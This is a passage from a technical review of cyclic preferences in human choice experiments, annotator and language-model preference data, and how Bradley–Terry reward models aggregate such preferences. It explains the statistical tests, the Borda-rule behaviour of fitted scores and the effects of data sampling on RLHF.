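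The fourth set also violates the triangle inequality. The pooled probabilities of choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z are 0.715, 0.645 and 0.73, which add up to 2.09. By the same reasoning as for May's totals, at least 9% of the sets of answers must have been cyclic. The total doesn't show whether preference or error caused the cycles.

Butler and Pogrebna added a test in which students chose from all three lotteries at once. If people draw from consistent rankings, they cannot pick X from the three more often than they pick it over Y alone or over Z alone. The same limit applies to Y and Z. In all five sets whose pooled choices violated WST, at least one lottery exceeded its limit. In the fourth set, 48.5% of students chose Y from the three, although its limit was 28.5%.

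The test depends on people's preferences between two options staying the same when a third is added. But Butler and Pogrebna found that many students who chose Z over the certain payment Y preferred Y once X was also available. A student with a consistent ranking in each situation could break the limits this way, so the repeated cycles are better evidence of cyclic preferences than the broken limits are.

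Birnbaum applied his true-and-error model to these data and found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of students had a true cyclic preference in those sets, always in the opposite direction to the cycle the likelier-winner rule would produce. Setting the share of cyclic preferences to zero made the fit significantly worse in eight sets, but most of the estimated shares were smaller or less certain.

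In the set with the 51% estimate, 33 students showed the cycle in the first round but not the second, while only 13 did the reverse. The model cannot account for this difference because it assumes that true preferences stay the same between rounds. Students had ranked each set of three lotteries between the rounds, which may have made some of them more consistent. The model fit the other two sets well, so they are stronger evidence that a substantial minority had cyclic preferences.

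### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to look for cyclic preferences. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and they make more errors when they are nearly indifferent. A fast choice is therefore more likely than a slow one to reflect what someone prefers.

Their test infers that a person prefers A to B if, for every possible deadline, the person chose A before it at least as often as B, and more often for at least one deadline. Suppose v is how far A is ahead of B in the person's mind at the moment of choice, with negative values when B is ahead. The argument then has three steps:

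1. If speed depends only on the size of v, choices made before a deadline are those in which v was further from zero than some threshold k. Passing the test means that v is above k at least as often as it is below −k, whatever the value of k.
2. Large leads for A are therefore at least as common as equally large leads for B, so the average of v is positive.
3. If each item has a value at every moment, even a changing one, the average leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. They cannot all be positive, so a person who passes the test on all three pairs must have a cyclic preference.

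In the earlier pool of three rankings with evenly spaced scores, the test would correctly find no cycle. Two groups narrowly favour A over B, while the third favours B by twice as much. If response speed depended on strength of preference in the same way for everyone, the third group would answer first, so B would lead among the choices made before a short deadline, even though A wins two thirds of all the choices.

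Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people chose between five gambles in a brain scanner, judging every pair 20 times. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* had used an index to label some of these 30 as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised that index in a commentary for lacking a quantitative model of choice.

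The test determined the preference for 57% of pairs in the first experiment and 77% in the second. Among the loops of items where it determined every preference, an average of 19% per person were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Of the cycles that violated WST, 19% in the first experiment and 40% in the second passed the stricter test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard the remaining violations as inconclusive, since either noise or cyclic preferences could have produced them.

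They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles they found. That follows from the theorem if the response-time distributions are exact, but these experiments estimate them from limited data. In one of their examples, a participant in the scanner chose one gamble over another in 18 of 20 trials, which leaves only two response times for the other gamble. The theorem also requires that preference strength and response speed be related in the same way throughout. If someone answers quickly in one state of mind and slowly in another for reasons unrelated to preference strength, fast choices no longer reliably indicate strong preferences.

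### What data could separate the explanations

Researchers can separate cyclic preferences from a mixture of consistent ones only if they have each person judge all three pairs and record that person's answers together. Tversky's data survive only as proportions for each pair, so nobody can now check whether his participants' choices were cyclic within individual rounds.

Each person should also answer every question at least twice within a period short enough for preferences to stay the same. Researchers can use the repetitions to estimate the error rate, and the order of the answers can reveal drift. But researchers have no agreed way to choose the gap between repetitions. If it is too short, people may remember their previous answer, and if it is too long, their preferences may have changed. Birnbaum argues that researchers should test the effect of different gaps instead of assuming that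 a few filler questions make the answers independent.

Response times can help distinguish weak preferences from strong ones if there are enough repetitions to compare the times for both choices. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say they have no preference, so that forced guesses between equally good options do not look like cycles.

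## What data from annotators and language models show

Datasets for training reward models are far larger than any choice experiment, but no one seems to have published a count of majority cycles among the people who compare language model responses. The cycles reported in recent work come from language models, from votes that rank whole models, and from benchmark scores. Pooling explains some of these cycles, and random error, position bias or similarity between items could explain others.

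### Human preference datasets

Counting cycles in human preferences requires several people to judge the same three or more responses to a prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the Community Alignment dataset has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, an earlier dataset that the paper describes as lacking the same overlap between annotators.

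Ten annotators are still too few to establish a majority on a single pair. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least nine of the ten to choose the same response. If the pool's true probability of choosing that response is 2/3, this happens about 10% of the time. The four labels per comparison in MultiPref can never pass the test, because even a unanimous result is too likely to occur by chance. HelpSteer3-Preference has up to five labels per comparison, but filtering removed much of the disagreement.

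*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a dataset in which volunteers ranked replies to the same prompt. According to *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), at least three people evaluated each message. The developers merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, which accepts majorities from the strongest to the weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Anyone with the individual rankings could count the cycles, but the count would be hard to interpret because panels of three often form cycles by chance. In the earlier example where 52% of a pool ranked A, B, C, the pool had no cycle, but 18% of panels of three drawn from it did.

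Some ways of asking the question rule out cycles. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three Malaysian participants judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, marking each response as acceptable or not. At least two responses had majority support in 79% of the prompts, which shows that people often accept several responses. But these judgments cannot reveal a cycle. A's lead over B is the number of people who accept only A minus the number who accept only B, which equals A's total minus B's total, so the leads always follow the order of the totals.

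### How many labels a cycle needs

The number of labels needed to show that a pair has a majority depends on how far its true probability p is from 1/2. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the majority, the usual approximation is

n = [(0.822 + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 1/2)]²

A cycle needs three such majorities. If the three tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The table therefore also gives the number of labels per pair needed for an 80% chance of detecting the whole cycle.

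| True probability on each pair | Labels to detect one majority | Labels per pair to detect all three | Total for the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 53 | 82 | 250 |
| 0.56 | 430 | 670 | 2,000 |
| 0.527 | 2,100 | 3,300 | 9,900 |

The first row is the strongest evenly balanced cycle that consistent rankers can produce. The last row is the earlier pool of three equal groups whose members choose the better of two neighbouring items 73% of the time. Even in the best case, a single prompt needs about 250 labels, but the datasets above have three to about ten per comparison.

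A dataset with thousands of prompts could show whether cycles are common overall, even without identifying which prompts have them. Researchers would first need to estimate how many cycles arise by chance in small panels, which depends on how divided the annotators are on each prompt. They would also need each annotator's individual answers, because a merged ranking contains no cycles.

### Votes between models and between measures

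Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes provide many labels per pair of models, but they pool different prompts as well as different people. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting methods to 33,000 of these conversations, which involved 20 models. One method placed three low-ranked models on the same level because they formed a cycle, while three other methods ranked them in order. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so each pair received about 170 votes on average, including ties. That is too few to establish a 56% majority reliably, and the cycle may have arisen by chance among models of similar quality.

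*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. In its Arena comparisons, a Bradley–Terry ranking kept this order 77% of the time. A ranking fitted to all the votes can reverse a narrow majority even when there is no cycle, so the other 23% does not measure how often cycles occur.

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail for reasons unrelated to disagreement. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict, because near-copies differ in only a few details and are easier to compare. Suppose A and B are two versions of one model and C is a rival, with p(A,B) = 0.70, p(B,C) = 0.55 and p(A,C) = 0.65. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) fails because 0.65 is less than 0.70, but the majorities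 still rank the models A, B, C. Correcting for similarity barely changed the order of the Arena leaderboard.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated six measures of language models, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each measure orders the models consistently, apart from near-ties, so the cycles come from pooling the measures. The search covered all 20 sets of three measures and every set of three models with complete data, and one cycle was enough to count a subject. The result is therefore little evidence of how often a typical set of three models forms a cycle.

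Researchers also build cycles deliberately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) made cyclic test data from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on four criteria, by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. These datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, can be used to test whether a preference model can represent cycles, but they are not evidence that annotators produce cycles.

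### Repeated choices by seven language models

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times, so labels are no longer scarce. It may also behave like a pool of annotators. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that language models learn from text by millions of authors and then from feedback by many annotators. They propose that a model's answers may follow one consistent ordering on some occasions and a different one on others. They mean this to describe the model's choices, not its internal mechanism.

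The tests covered seven models with publicly available weights and between 7 and 35 billion parameters. There were four tasks, each with 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. In three of them, the models chose the funnier joke, the larger US city or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the fourth, they chose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples of each. The options had random letters as labels.

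The first question was whether one score per item could explain the answers. The test has three steps:

1. Rank the 50 items by Borda score, which is an item's average probability of being chosen over the others.
2. For every three items A, B and C in that order, calculate how far p(A,C) falls below the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), counting it as zero if it does not. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.55 give a shortfall of 0.15. The average over all sets of three is the SST deficit.
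3. Fit a curve that turns differences in Borda score into choice probabilities and never decreases. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve, with the same number of comparisons as the real data, and see how often their deficit is as large as the real one.

The third step is necessary because random sampling produces some deficit even when SST holds. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test for each wording and order separately, and the results remained significant at the 5% level, so pooling over wordings or orders cannot fully explain the excess. The size of the excess varied greatly, with a median across wordings and orders of 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

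The test has some weaknesses. Differences in Borda score only approximate differences in the underlying scores, and the argument for using them assumes that the scores are close together. The published procedure also draws two letters for each pair and uses them for all of that pair's comparisons. If an item keeps its letter when the order is reversed, a model that favours that letter will give the item an advantage in all of them, which could increase the deficit. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with the letters held fixed.

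A significant shortfall can also occur without a majority cycle. The shortfall in the second step is 0.15, even though the majorities rank the items in the order A, B, C. Chawla and colleagues do give an example of a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. However, their main results measure average shortfalls, so they do not show how common such cycles are.

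Chawla and colleagues claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST). This is true under their narrow definition, in which each item has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, but not under the usual one. The usual definition covers any choice between items whose values vary, so it includes every mixture of strict rankings, even the three-ranking pool, which violates weak stochastic transitivity (WST). The test therefore rejects the narrow class of models, not random utility in general. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is itself a random utility model.

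### Fitting several orderings

Their mixture model extends the pool of Bradley–Terry annotators by adding random answers. With probability α(k), component k tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows its scores:

p(k; A,B) = α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) · σ(s(k;A) − s(k;B))

The pooled probability is an average over up to five components, weighted by their shares. Chawla and colleagues summarise the shares as an effective number of components. This number is 1 if one component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 2.6 for shares of 59%, 26% and 15%.

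Chawla and colleagues found those shares in the human Moral Machine data. The largest component tends to spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. The second spares doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. They do not interpret the third. On the same task, Gemma 4 31B has a single component, whose ranking correlates at 0.68 with that of the largest human component. DeepSeek-R1 14B has an effective number of 4.9 components.

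This is the closest the study comes to evidence about a human pool, and it fits the idea that the average combines opposing groups. But the percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people, because the model draws a component separately for each comparison and does not use information about who answered. Chawla and colleagues also do not report whether the human majorities form cycles.

To check whether the extra components were just fitting noise, they divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, so the training data included no comparisons of the pairs being predicted. The mixture predicted at least as well as one set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. Adding coin tosses to a single Bradley–Terry model did not account for these gains.

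The mixture's better predictions show that a single Bradley–Terry model is too restrictive, but they do not establish that a pool of orderings produced the answers. Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the mixture's components are real. They compared the mixture only with single-score models, not with models that violate SST in other ways, such as by comparing items on several attributes at once. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate correlated noise from a mixture. For example, if a language model's estimates for two similar cities rise and fall together, its choices may look as though they come from several orderings.

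Pooling does not fully explain these results. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit settled on one component, which cannot violate SST, but the choices still had significant deficits. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the median excess was 0.077. On jokes and city populations, the fits for most models had more than one component, but the mixture predicted held-out pairs little or no better than one set of scores. A fit with several components is therefore weak evidence of pooling by itself.

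The fit also uses only the number of wins for each pair, so Birnbaum's objection to inferring consistent preferences from proportions applies to it too. In simulations where the data came from such a mixture, the method recovered up to four components well. These simulations show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but not that the assumptions are true of language models.

When questions have correct answers, the components can't represent different values. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% both ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third, while the largest component ranked it 41st. Of the sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8% violated SST, compared with an average of 5.7%. An appendix gives this model's overall rate as 42%, so the two figures presumably come from different ways of counting. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern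 structured confusion. The components may still form a pool of conflicting beliefs about a few cities.

### Cycles as measurement error

Developers who use a language model as a judge often treat cycles as mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that has one good response and three worse ones for each prompt. Each judge compared every pair of the four responses. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. In a further test, Qwen3-32B's rate ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four instruction prompts. Each figure comes from a single judge, so disagreement between annotators cannot explain the cycles, although one judge may still draw on several orderings.

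Occasional random errors are enough to produce such rates. If a judge has a fixed ranking of four responses and errs independently on 2.3% of comparisons, about 6.7% of prompts will contain a cycle. With the instruction prompt that gave the 6.7% rate, Qwen3-32B made many more errors than that, picking the good response over a worse one 85.7% of the time. If it had erred at random on 14% of comparisons, across all six pairs, about a third of the prompts would have had a cycle. Most of its mistakes must therefore fit some consistent ranking, so a judge with a low cycle rate can still be inaccurate.

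The cycle rate also depends on how often the judge declares a tie. The instruction prompt that produced the fewest cycles had the lowest accuracy, 76.8%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, and a tied pair cannot be part of a cycle.

Position bias can produce cycles without random error or conflicting opinions. If three responses are equally good and the judge always picks the one it sees first, showing it A before B, B before C, and C before A produces a cycle. Repeating the questions in the same order will reproduce it. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that non-transitivity correlated strongly with the effect of position on the judge's answers. But position bias cannot explain the results of Chawla and colleagues, because the deficits remained when every comparison used the same order.

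Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove cycles before training. Their method first orders the responses, mainly by wins minus losses. It then discards the judgments that contradict this order and scores each response by its wins minus losses in the remaining judgments. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and nothing else separates them, the method has to drop one of the three judgments. Dropping the judgment that C beats A gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1, which rank A first. This may restore the correct order if the cycle was an error, but if the true majorities were cyclic, the ranking is an artifact of the method.

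A model trained on the filtered scores won 52.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.6% for one trained on plain win rates. HodgeRank, which fits scores without discarding any judgments, reached 52.5%. The standard deviations between runs were about one percentage point, so these differences are weak evidence that the discarded judgments were errors. In simulations, 85% of discarded judgments were errors, but the simulated judges had a true ranking and made only random mistakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues accept that their method may remove valid preferences when responses excel in different ways.

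Filtering can also remove evidence of cycles when it isn't meant to. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained their reward models on a selected 26 million. In the large-scale stage, they kept a pair without relabelling it if their best reward model was sufficiently confident in the recorded choice. That model gives each response one score, so its scores can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle. At least one choice will look doubtful even if all three accurately record majority preferences. The trained models did very well on seven benchmarks, which supports using this filtering to improve single-score models. But researchers can't use the filtered data to estimate how often cycles occur in the original preferences.

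### What would decide between the readings

Repeating each comparison many times, with the items presented in each order equally often, would show whether a judge's cycles are random errors. A judge with one score per item may produce a cycle in a single round, but its choice probabilities satisfy WST, so the cycle should disappear from the majority choices as repetitions accumulate. Unlike the SST deficit, Toyoda's likelihood-ratio test could check WST directly.

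If WST fails, the next check is whether the probabilities lie in the linear ordering polytope. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data support one model over another, to compare both conditions with an unrestricted model of language models' choices. Probabilities outside the polytope would rule out a stable mixture of consistent orderings, but finding them inside would not prove that such a mixture produced them.

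Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, prove that asking annotators for the best of three responses can reveal differences in the structure of disagreement that do not appear in any pairwise probability. Suppose 60% of one pool rank A, B, C and 40% rank C, B, A. In another pool, 20% rank A, B, C and the rest answer at random. In both pools, p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are all 0.6. But nobody in the first pool picks B as the best, while about 27% of the second pool do. The comparison assumes that adding a third option does not change people's preferences between the other two. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, it seems to have changed them.

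The most direct evidence would come from linking each annotator's answers across pairs. If annotators hold different firm orderings, a person's choice on one pair helps predict their choices on others, which would not happen if everyone shared one ranking and made independent errors. Separate samples from a language model can't be linked to a single annotator in this way, but a researcher could ask for all three comparisons in one response. Finding that most responses were consistent but followed different orderings would support the idea of a pool. However, the model might adjust later answers to fit earlier ones, so the researcher would also have to compare these answers with separately sampled ones.

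Researchers could test human annotators as in the choice experiments, by having each person judge all three pairs twice. For three responses to one prompt, they would need about 80 annotators if each majority were 2/3, and about 670 if each were 56%.

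## What a single-score reward model learns from a cyclic pool

Developers fit reward models to preference datasets even though nobody has shown how often the annotators behind them form majority cycles. A trained reward model gives each response a single score, even when the pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores depend on the strength of each majority, which pairs the annotators compared, and how the model represents the responses.

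### When scores can match every majority

Liu and colleagues set a weak test for a reward model. It passes if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. The scores don't have to predict any probabilities. Theorem 2.1 in their paper states that, if no pair is tied, scores that pass this test exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. The proof is short:

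1. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores that pass would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The same goes for longer cycles.
2. Now suppose there is no cycle. Then some response beats all the others. Otherwise every response would lose to at least one other, and we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it. With a finite number of responses, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, completing a cycle.
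3. Give the unbeaten response the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

The test does not constrain tied pairs, so the result also holds when there are ties. In the earlier pool split evenly between BCA and CAB, everyone prefers C to A and the other two pairs are tied. Scores of 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A pass the test, although no majority prefers C to B or B to A.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find suitable scores when they exist. Training usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, and the resulting scores can give a different order.

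### Fitting the even cycle

The pool has three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3. The table shows the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit this pool, assuming unlimited labels and that each response's score can take any value. Only the differences between scores matter. The true value of p(A,C) is 0.33 throughout.

| Comparisons in the data | A | B | C | Order | Predicted p(A,C) |
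|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| A–B twice as often as the others | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0 | A, C, B | 0.53 |
| All pairs equally often, with a copy of B added | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| No A–C comparisons | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | A, B, C | 0.80 |

If each pair is compared equally often, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons against one rival and one third against the other, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 1/2 for every comparison. Its average loss is 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A predictor that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637, so the reward model's loss is only about 0.057 nats above the minimum. A pool in which everyone tossed a coin would produce the same equal scores, so someone who sees only the reward model can't tell a cycle of two-thirds majorities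 from indifference.

If annotators compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, A scores about 0.27 higher than B and about 0.13 higher than C, even though two thirds of the pool prefer C to A. The fit also scores C above B, although two thirds prefer B to C. The resulting order, A, C, B, agrees with only one of the three majorities and predicts half of the training labels. The order A, B, C would predict 58% of them, so minimising the Bradley–Terry loss does not always maximise the number of labels predicted correctly.

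Leaving out a pair has a larger effect. Without A–C comparisons, the model matches p(A,B) and p(B,C) exactly by putting A 0.69 points above B and B 0.69 points above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Testing the model on new labels for the same two pairs would not reveal this error, because it predicts both probabilities exactly. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) use this case in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* to show how much the result depends on which pairs are sampled. Leaving out A–B instead puts B first, and leaving out B–C puts C first.

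Duplicate responses can also create an order among the scores. Suppose the data contain a second response, B′, that is practically the same as B. B and B′ each lose to A two thirds of the time and beat C two thirds of the time, so adding B′ raises A's score and puts A first and C last.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models naturally generate many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies partly reflects how developers sampled the responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. In this example, giving B and B′ half the weight of the others makes all the scores equal again. But in general, the result depends on how developers measure similarity.

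The differences in the table are small, but further training can magnify them. If training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point reaches its optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to

starting probability · e^(score / penalty)

Suppose the language model is equally likely at first to give A, B or C, and the penalty coefficient is 0.05, which is within the range Pásztor and colleagues tried. With the scores from the second row, the trained model gives A 93% of the time, C 6% and B less than 1%. The pool is symmetrical, so the skew toward A comes entirely from the extra A–B labels. As the coefficient approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1.

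### Why the fit follows Borda scores

If annotators compare every pair equally often, there is a simple rule for the order of the fitted scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that it is the order of the Borda scores, the responses' average probabilities of being chosen over the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a brief proof:

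1. Raising r(A) slightly changes the loss on the pair A and B at the rate σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(A,B). At the minimum, these rates add up to zero over all of A's rivals.
2. A's average predicted probability of winning therefore equals its average actual probability, which is its Borda score.
3. Let f(t) be the predicted probability that a response with score t beats one drawn at random from the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as 1/2. This function is the same for every response and increases with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

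Zermelo's original work contained the equality in the second step for data that follow the model. The proof above does not require the data to follow the model, so it also covers cyclic pools. It assumes that each response can be given any score. If some response always wins, the best score for it is infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores.

For annotators with strict rankings, a response's Borda score is the share of other responses that an annotator ranks below it, averaged over annotators. The fit therefore adds up each response's positions in the rankings. In the even cycle, one group ranks each response first, another ranks it second and the other ranks it third, so all three responses get the same total.

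An uneven cycle produces an order. With three responses and equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fit preserves a majority preference only if its lead over 1/2 is larger than the average of the other two leads. The smallest majority in an uneven cycle always fails this condition, and if two tie for smallest, both fail. The middle one may fail too. For example, if p(A,B) is 0.70, p(B,C) is 0.60 and p(C,A) is 0.58, the Borda scores are 0.56 for A, 0.49 for C and 0.45 for B. The reward model then ranks C above B and A above C, against majorities of 60% and 58%.

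The earlier 60/40 pool, in which a firm minority and a mild majority hold opposite rankings, has Borda scores of 0.515 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.485 for C. The fitted order is therefore A, B, C, which contradicts the 53% majority for C over A. The model gives C a 48% chance of beating A, an error of only five percentage points, but enough to reverse the pool's preference.

### Distortion without a cycle

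The Borda rule can also contradict majority preferences when those preferences are consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to green. It wins seven individual comparisons, against six for blue and two for green.

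A Bradley–Terry fit with equal counts puts red about 0.3 points above blue and predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but 60% of the group prefer blue. Because there is no cycle, some scores would match all the majorities, but training does not produce them. The fit does not follow the majority's ranking even though three of the five people share the same complete ranking.

If the data contained only red and blue, blue would have the higher score. Everyone considers green worse than red, so adding green gives red extra wins and moves red into first place, even though green itself has no chance of winning. For language models, this means the score of a good response can depend on which bad responses developers happened to sample alongside it.

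Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the three people who favour blue falsely rank green above red, red's total falls to four wins, and blue comes first because it still has six while green has five. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reward models therefore share a known weakness of Borda voting, the incentive to misreport preferences.

They also measured what happens when one reward model learns from labels based on different criteria. In their experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half recorded which was less harmful. They then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

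| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the last row by the Borda rule: a very helpful answer can gain enough on one criterion to make up for the other. The theorem does not strictly apply, because each prompt in the dataset has only two responses and the reward model's parameters are shared across prompts. The experiment does not test for cycles, but it shows that a trained reward model can learn a compromise between two criteria that neither group of labels supports by itself.

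### When responses share features

Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It shows that the fitted scores can contradict the majorities even when every pair has the same number of comparisons, and that the model can score B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

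For example, suppose each response has an accuracy rating and a length rating, both measured relative to B. Eighty percent of annotators value accuracy plus length, and the other 20% value accuracy minus length.

| Response | Accuracy | Length | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −8 | 1 | 17 | −0.14 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 70 | −10 | 1.18 |
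| D | 30 | −40 | −10 | 70 | −0.81 |

Annotators follow these values without error and compare every pair equally often. The larger group ranks the responses C, A, B, D and the smaller group ranks them D, A, B, C. Both groups prefer A to B, but the fitted model scores B higher and gives A a 46% chance of beating B.

The model goes wrong because it gives length about four times as much weight as accuracy, although every annotator weights them equally. C and D are both far more accurate than B, but 80% of annotators prefer C to B and 80% prefer B to D. Together, these comparisons suggest that accuracy hardly matters and that longer responses are better. The comparison between A and B shows that accuracy matters, but their accuracy differs only slightly, so this comparison has little influence on the fit. With free scores, A would rank above B, because a response that everyone prefers to another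 always has the higher Borda score.

Scores based on the larger group's own weights would match all the majorities, so the features are adequate here, but minimising the loss produces different weights. Ge and colleagues' result covers a broad family of loss functions, so replacing the logistic curve with another standard choice does not remove the problem. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that the same failure occurs in richer kinds of reward model and that suitable weighting of the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent it.

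More detailed features might seem to be the obvious remedy. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that they have a cost. A model must give the same score to any responses that its features cannot distinguish. Dong and colleagues split the loss above the minimum into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss measures the information lost when different responses have the same features. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining probabilities are from any that a single score per response could produce.

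The even cycle illustrates this. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057 nats per comparison. Now suppose the features cannot distinguish A from C. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so to the model, A and C are one response that beats B half the time. The cycle is no longer visible and the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison.

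Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss. The bound has two parts, and as features become more detailed, one falls and the other can rise. They tested this on simulated data and three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. With more detailed features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that the most detailed representation may not be the best.

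The even cycle does not support that conclusion, because the total is 0.057 with either set of features. More generally, if the finer features keep every distinction that the coarser ones make, a model can still assign all the scores it could assign before, so its best possible fit to the pooled probabilities cannot get worse. Any rise in the measured total must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or a limited sample. The decomposition is still useful because it shows that a reward model with coarse features may hide a cycle without resolving it.

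The agreement cost is positive whenever the probabilities fail the earlier log-odds test, which can happen without a cycle. For example, the pooled probabilities of two opposing blocs of 60% and 40% fail the test, although their majority preferences are consistent. The agreement cost therefore also doesn't measure how common cycles are.

### One label for each pair

Reward models work well in practice despite breaking many rules of good aggregation. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this is because the method does respect majorities under mild assumptions. If the majorities form a ranking, the scores follow it (pairwise majority consistency), and if there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest score (Condorcet consistency). In Dong and colleagues' summary, the assumption is that a single evaluator labels each comparison.

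The Borda rule shows why this assumption is enough when the data include every pair. With one label per pair, the "majority" on a pair is that label, and a response's Borda score is the share of rivals it beats. If the labels on four responses form a ranking, the responses have three, two, one and zero wins, so the fitted scores follow the ranking. A response that beats all its rivals has more wins than any other, so it comes first even if the others form a cycle.

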